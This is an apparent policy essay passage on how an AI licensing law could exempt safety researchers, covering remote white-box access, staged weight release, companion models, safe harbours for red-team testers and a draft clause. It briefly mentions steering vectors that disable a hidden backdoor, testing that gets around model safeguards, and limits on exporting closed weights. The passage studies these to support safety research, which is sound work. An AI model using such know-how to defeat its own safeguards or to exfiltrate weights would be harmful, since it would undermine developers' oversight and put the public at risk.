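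Anthrax research grew because funding rose faster than the cost of each paper. AI safety researchers couldn't count on a similar increase. If their budgets stayed the same and a licence doubled the cost of a study, they could afford half as many studies.

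## Ways to write a research exemption

Schedule I has had a research exemption since 1970, so an AI law could include one and still leave researchers with the same problems drug researchers face. An exemption has to specify who qualifies, how quickly applicants get an answer, and where researchers can obtain a model to study. Most proposals cover only one or two of these.

### Who qualifies, and how soon

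The simplest exemption depends on purpose. A law could exempt from its licensing rules anyone who studies a model to make it safer. These researchers would file nothing, so they would avoid the repeated reviews that drug researchers described to GAO. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses such a test. It takes the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which covers work done solely to find or fix a flaw, and extends it to research on any unwanted behaviour in an AI system. The FRONTIER Act's clause on sharing models and export law's exclusion for fundamental research also depend partly on purpose.

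But a stated purpose is hard to check. Someone who wants a model's help with malware can describe the requests as a test of its safeguards. Honest researchers may struggle to claim a safety purpose, because useful work often starts as general research, as Cammarata's study of neurons did. A list of covered activities, such as recording a model's internal activity, would be easier to apply, because logs are more reliable evidence of what someone did than of why they did it.

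Another option is to register institutions instead of projects. A university would register once and then approve its own people and studies. Longpre and colleagues propose a similar system for closed models. Developers would let universities and nonprofits authorise their own researchers. The developers would trace each organisation's use through its API keys and hold it responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

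With registration, a researcher wouldn't have to ask the government again whenever she changed her protocol or moved to another building. The HALT Fentanyl Act does part of this for drugs. But a university that must answer for every researcher has reason to be stricter than the government. If the whole campus could lose access because of one student's misuse, the compliance office may refuse anything unusual. People without an institution, including the pseudonymous group that challenged Goodfire's neuron counts, would also need another route to access. Longpre and colleagues add that developers might accept only a few partners and exclude their critics.

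A research exemption can limit delays through approval by default, which means an application succeeds if the agency doesn't refuse it by a deadline. The HALT Act's 30-day notice works roughly this way, and its problems suggest that researchers also need a dated receipt that suppliers will accept as proof. An agency can still get around the deadline by asking for more information just before it expires, or by refusing applications it hasn't had time to read. To make this harder, a law could allow only one request for information and require a reason for every refusal.

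Default approval might also let a dangerous application through because nobody read it. The developer can close the account of a researcher who works on its computers, but once she has a copy of the weights, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back. Default approval therefore suits remote access better than transfers of closed weights.

### Remote access to a model's internals

Researchers can already do white-box work on large open-weight models without holding the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, hosts the models. Researchers run experiments on them through a programming library called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two work together.

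The researcher writes code that specifies where in the model to look and what to change. NNsight converts this code into a graph that shows where each operation connects to the model's own computation, and sends the graph to NDIF. NDIF's machines run the model with those operations inserted and return the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and uses three lines of code to set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then writes "lie" instead of "truth".

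Researchers can read the activity at every layer, the scores behind the model's predictions, and the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect the result. They can also overwrite activity, alter weights and run training loops. These changes affect only their own experiment, so many people can safely share one running model. The original weights, the software that runs the model and any activity researchers don't save all stay on NDIF's machines.

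The service is free for researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Its models include Llama-3.1-405B, which few university laboratories could run themselves. The service can also load other models on request, including copies saved at different stages of training, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that uses a compatible design on its own hardware.

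Such services help even without legal restrictions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much better open models were available. Cost and engineering are probably part of the reason.

NDIF doesn't offer closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt their system without revealing their weights, and they mention that Anthropic built an internal tool, Garçon, that lets its staff inspect models on a remote cluster. So the engineering looks feasible, but a company would have to want to give outsiders this kind of access.

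It would also need tighter security than NDIF, whose users can work with a copy of the weights. That does little harm when the weights are public, but the host of a closed model would have to stop users from saving the weights and limit how much other data they could export. If a model had a trillion two-byte weights and each account could export one gigabyte a day, exporting all the weights through one account would take 2,000 days. If a layer's activity consisted of 10,000 two-byte numbers per word, a researcher could still export that activity for 50,000 words a day, which is enough for many experiments.

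Such a limit wouldn't stop someone from using the exported data to train an imitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that deep access can also help a user reconstruct parts of a model. It recommends accounts that expire, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and records of everything evaluators do. Cryptographic methods could reveal less to each side, but they aren't yet efficient enough for companies to rely on at scale.

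Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They would consider the highest level for models that are far more capable than earlier ones. The length of access also matters. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

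Remote access makes sharing a model safer, but the developer remains the only supplier. The developer could offer too little computing time, replace the model halfway through a study, or close the account of a researcher whose findings it disliked.

### How many approvals one group would need

Suppose a university group has six members, two of them foreign nationals. It studies three closed models from three developers at two sites in the same city, and changes its protocol twice a year. The table shows how many decisions the group needs from outside bodies before it can start or continue its work.

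| Approval | Project-by-project licensing | Institutional registration | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to do research | 6 (3 models × 2 sites) | 1 | 0 |
| Protocol changes | 12 (2 changes × 6 licences) | 0 | 0 |
| Export licences | 6 (2 people × 3 models) | 6 | 0 |
| Developers' consent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total for the year | 27 | 10 | 3 |

The first column follows the DEA's traditional approach, with each licence covering one protocol, one model and one site. The first two columns assume that the group holds the weights and that each export licence covers one foreign member's access to one model at both sites. The third assumes that remote use requires neither a government research licence nor an export licence. All three assume that every protocol change affects all the work, that every approval lasts a year, and that nobody refuses an approval.

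With *m* models, *s* sites, *c* protocol changes and *f* foreign members, project licensing requires *ms*(1 + *c*) + *fm* + *m* approvals. Registration requires 1 + *fm* + *m*, and remote access requires *m*. A fourth model would therefore add nine approvals under project licensing, three under registration and one under remote access.

Six of the ten approvals under registration are export licences, so a law that simplified research licences but not export rules would leave most of the approvals in place. If Congress treated remote use as an export, the number of approvals for remote access would rise from three to nine.

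The delays could matter more than the number of applications. If each of the three rounds of project licensing took 95 days, the DEA average that R Street reports, the group would spend 285 days of the year waiting for decisions, even if it filed each round's applications together. It could continue its existing work during the second and third waits, but each new protocol would start more than three months late.

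### Releasing weights in stages

Researchers have less need for an exemption if a model's weights eventually become public. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a company could release them in stages. A limited group would first query the model through a monitored service. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's machines, and vetted safety researchers could get white-box access. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. While it hosted the model, the company could watch for misuse and cut off individual users.

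Staged access offers a way around the circularity that critics see in Schedule I, because people could study the model closely before anyone decided whether publication was safe. Each stage would produce evidence for the next decision.

Before publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

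Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should advance a model to the next stage or hold it back. Without such criteria, a developer could keep a model at a hosted stage indefinitely and still say it was moving toward openness. Thinking Machines may have a commercial reason to stay at that stage because it has a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker. A law could require the developer either to advance the model by a set date or to publish its reasons for waiting.

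*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users. That would resemble the DEA's closed system, though a single leak could defeat the restriction.

### Small companions to closed models

Upadhyay and colleagues would require companies to publish an "analog model", a small version of each closed frontier model. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the original, a similar architecture and the same training data, and the company would use distillation to make it imitate the original. The company would have to release the weights one to three months after the original's release, with enough documentation for others to reproduce the training.

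This would weaken the developer's control of supply, since any laboratory could download the companion without applying to anyone. The companion would also be more like the closed model than an unrelated open-weight model is. For example, a companion to Claude would share Claude's training data, while GLM-5.2 doesn't.

The proposal works only if findings from a small model apply to a much larger one. Most of the direct evidence comes from the steering-vector experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues cite. In one set, a small network translated vectors from one model's internal activity to another's. The translated vectors disabled a hidden backdoor almost as well as vectors made for the larger model, differing by at most two percentage points. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and made-up facts, translated vectors typically performed within 5% to 10% of those made for the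 larger model.

The other team used a simpler mathematical translation, fitted to 100,000 randomly chosen tokens. A vector from GPT-2 Large reduced toxic text from the bigger GPT-2 XL by 20% to 25%, the same reduction as in GPT-2 Large. Both sets of experiments used less than $80 of computing time.

However, the models in these steering experiments differed in size by at most a factor of eight, from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, while frontier models would be 20 to 200 times larger than their companions. Upadhyay and colleagues do cite one experiment with a much wider gap, in which OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model. They say that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its normal performance, but in its own summary, OpenAI claimed only a level close to that of the older GPT-3.5. That experiment also tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one, not whether an explanation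 of the weak model's neurons holds for the strong one.

Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. They are less clear about how capable a companion should be. They cite evidence that compression can preserve nearly all of a large model's ability, but expect companions to be too limited to compete with the originals or do much harm. A weak companion could be as poor a substitute as the Mississippi cannabis was, but a very capable one would be useful to criminals as well as researchers.

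They put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter companion at $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of basic training. That looks much too low if the companion must learn from all the data used for the original. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 200,000 hours, which would cost roughly $2.5 million at their hourly price. A company that spends billions on AI could afford that, but would have to pay again for each model. Under the size rule, an 8-billion-parameter companion would also be too small for any original with more than 1.6 trillion parameters.

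The three-month delay also matters, because a company that releases a flagship model every 49 days would usually have replaced the original before the obligation came due.

### Safe harbours for testers

Developers' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so testing those safeguards can break the terms. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits under computer-access and copyright law. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from account suspension, or at least give them a fair appeal.

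In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and usually keep details confidential for up to 90 days. The company wouldn't have the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith.

This proposal addresses the chilling effect more directly than the others. The evidence for that effect comes mainly from discussions among Longpre, the co-authors and their colleagues. They note that this evidence leaves out people who were deterred from such research entirely.

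Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked Congress to put the protection into law because several companies had told them they wouldn't change their policies until the government required it. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Participating companies promise not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else sues them.

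Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", says HackerOne's Ilona Cohen, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company's promise can't protect anyone from prosecution, so testers whose work might be criminal need protection from the government as well.

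An attacker could claim to be a tester after getting caught. Longpre and colleagues answer that the safe harbour would protect only people who had followed its rules, and a court could check afterwards whether they had. That should defeat most false claims, though an attacker might already have got what he wanted. Safe harbours also don't give researchers any new access, so someone protected while testing Fable's safeguards still couldn't examine its internals.

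### Safe harbours for people who publish models

Publishers of open-weight models face a different risk, that a law will make them responsible for what strangers do with their work. California has already dealt with this problem for other software. Its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 required operating system providers to ask users' ages, although some open-source systems have volunteer maintainers and no central accounts. Legislators later excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it.

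Slater (2026) concludes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should depend on what a developer actually knows and controls. A similar dispute arose over the provisions on revoking licences in California's AI Transparency Act. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in seeking amendments because open-source licences are normally irrevocable.

The exclusion for operating systems would be a poor model for dangerous AI, since a company could avoid its duties just by choosing a permissive licence. Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish their weights. Slater's principle allows for that, because a developer controls the testing it does before publication, even though it can't control what people do with downloaded copies. A safe harbour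 could therefore protect a university that had tested its fine-tuned model and described the results honestly, without requiring it to police later users.

AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving them this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation.

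Researchers could then plan around future releases, unlike the LSD investigators who lost their supplier when Sandoz withdrew. But companies could decline the offer, or satisfy its terms with models too weak to be useful. Congress would also need to prevent companies from using the cooperation to coordinate prices or shut out competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic may not find the offer attractive, since Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes both as favouring greater scrutiny of open-weight models.

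### A draft clause

A research exemption that combined the more useful parts of these designs might read as follows.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Covered activities | A researcher needs no project licence to test a covered model, record or change its internal activity, fine-tune it, or build tools that explain or monitor it. This exemption doesn't cover selling access to the model or to an altered version. |
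| Eligible people | A registered institution may authorise its own researchers. People without an institution may register directly after an identity check. The agency may not refuse anyone on grounds of nationality alone. |
| Security | Researchers must meet the duties listed for their form of access and the danger of the model. |
| Deadline | The agency must issue a dated receipt immediately and decide within 30 days. It may ask for more information once, within the first 10 days. If it misses the deadline, the researcher may begin remote work, and any request to hold closed weights goes to the appeal panel. |
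| Appeal | A researcher may appeal against a refusal or a suspension, including one under an emergency order. An independent panel must rule within 30 days, and the researcher may then go to court. |
| Right to publish | Neither the agency nor a developer may block findings because they are unfavourable. A developer may ask for up to 90 days to fix a security flaw, and may remove weights and trade secrets. The researcher may say that it did so. |
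| Public statistics | Each year the agency must publish the number of applications, refusals and appeals, the median and longest waits, and the number of confirmed leaks for each form of access. |
| Expiry | The restriction on models and this exemption expire together after three years, unless Congress renews both. |

The security duties could increase in four steps.

| What the researcher uses | Duties |
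|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | None beyond those that apply to everyone |
| Remote access to a closed model | An identity check, a secure account, activity logs and a limit on exported data |
| A copy of a closed model's weights | A named custodian, isolated machines and an inspection before delivery |
| A closed model that tests show could help cause mass deaths | Work only on the host's machines or in a clean room |

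*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a clean room as an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of a leak.

Export law would also need to change to match the rule on nationality, or the group of six would still need export licences. The expiry rule covers both the restriction and the exemption because, if only the exemption expired, researchers would lose their protection while the restriction remained. To get some evidence of the chilling effect, the agency could also anonymously survey researchers, including those who never applied, about studies they had abandoned.

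This clause doesn't require developers to share closed models. Congress could require the largest developers either to provide remote white-box access or to publish a companion model. Remote access would take engineers' time and computing power, while publishing a companion model would permanently release another set of weights. Remote access seems better for the most dangerous models, provided someone other than the developer decides who gets it.

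### Whether research would become a loophole

The main objection to any exemption is that people would falsely claim to be doing research. A criminal could do this to get a model with fewer safeguards, a foreign intelligence service to get weights, and a company to avoid a licence for commercial work.

The objection is strongest for copies of closed weights, where one dishonest recipient could do permanent harm. It barely applies to open weights, because a criminal can download them without pretending to be a researcher. A published method for defeating a model's safeguards can also help attackers until the developer fixes the flaw. Supporters of exemptions can understate this risk, as Klyman and colleagues do when they write that safety testing adds no safety risks.

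Keeping closed weights on the host's machines is probably the best remedy, provided that nobody can get them out through a remote account. This requires someone to build and run a service. An independent host could keep the developer from watching researchers' work, but it would be another place to steal the weights from.

Identity checks would stop some impostors but would also exclude people who work under pseudonyms. They would do little to stop a trusted researcher who decides to misuse a model. The host could detect that kind of misuse from logs, but would have to pay people to examine them.

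Companies that use research as a cover for product development are harder to exclude. A ban on all companies would shut out Goodfire, which did the neuron study, so the draft clause bars the sale of access instead. A company could still use what it learned to improve a commercial model. Congress could make publishing the results within a year a condition of the exemption, as evidence that the research was real. But this would be weak evidence now that AI can produce a plausible paper with little effort, and some results would be too dangerous to publish in full.

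Only large penalties would deter abuse, but they also frighten honest researchers, as scientists' worries about the select agent rules suggest. Congress could reserve the heaviest penalties for people who lie on an application or deliberately share closed weights, and let everyone else correct a mistake before losing access. Some careless researchers would then escape punishment.
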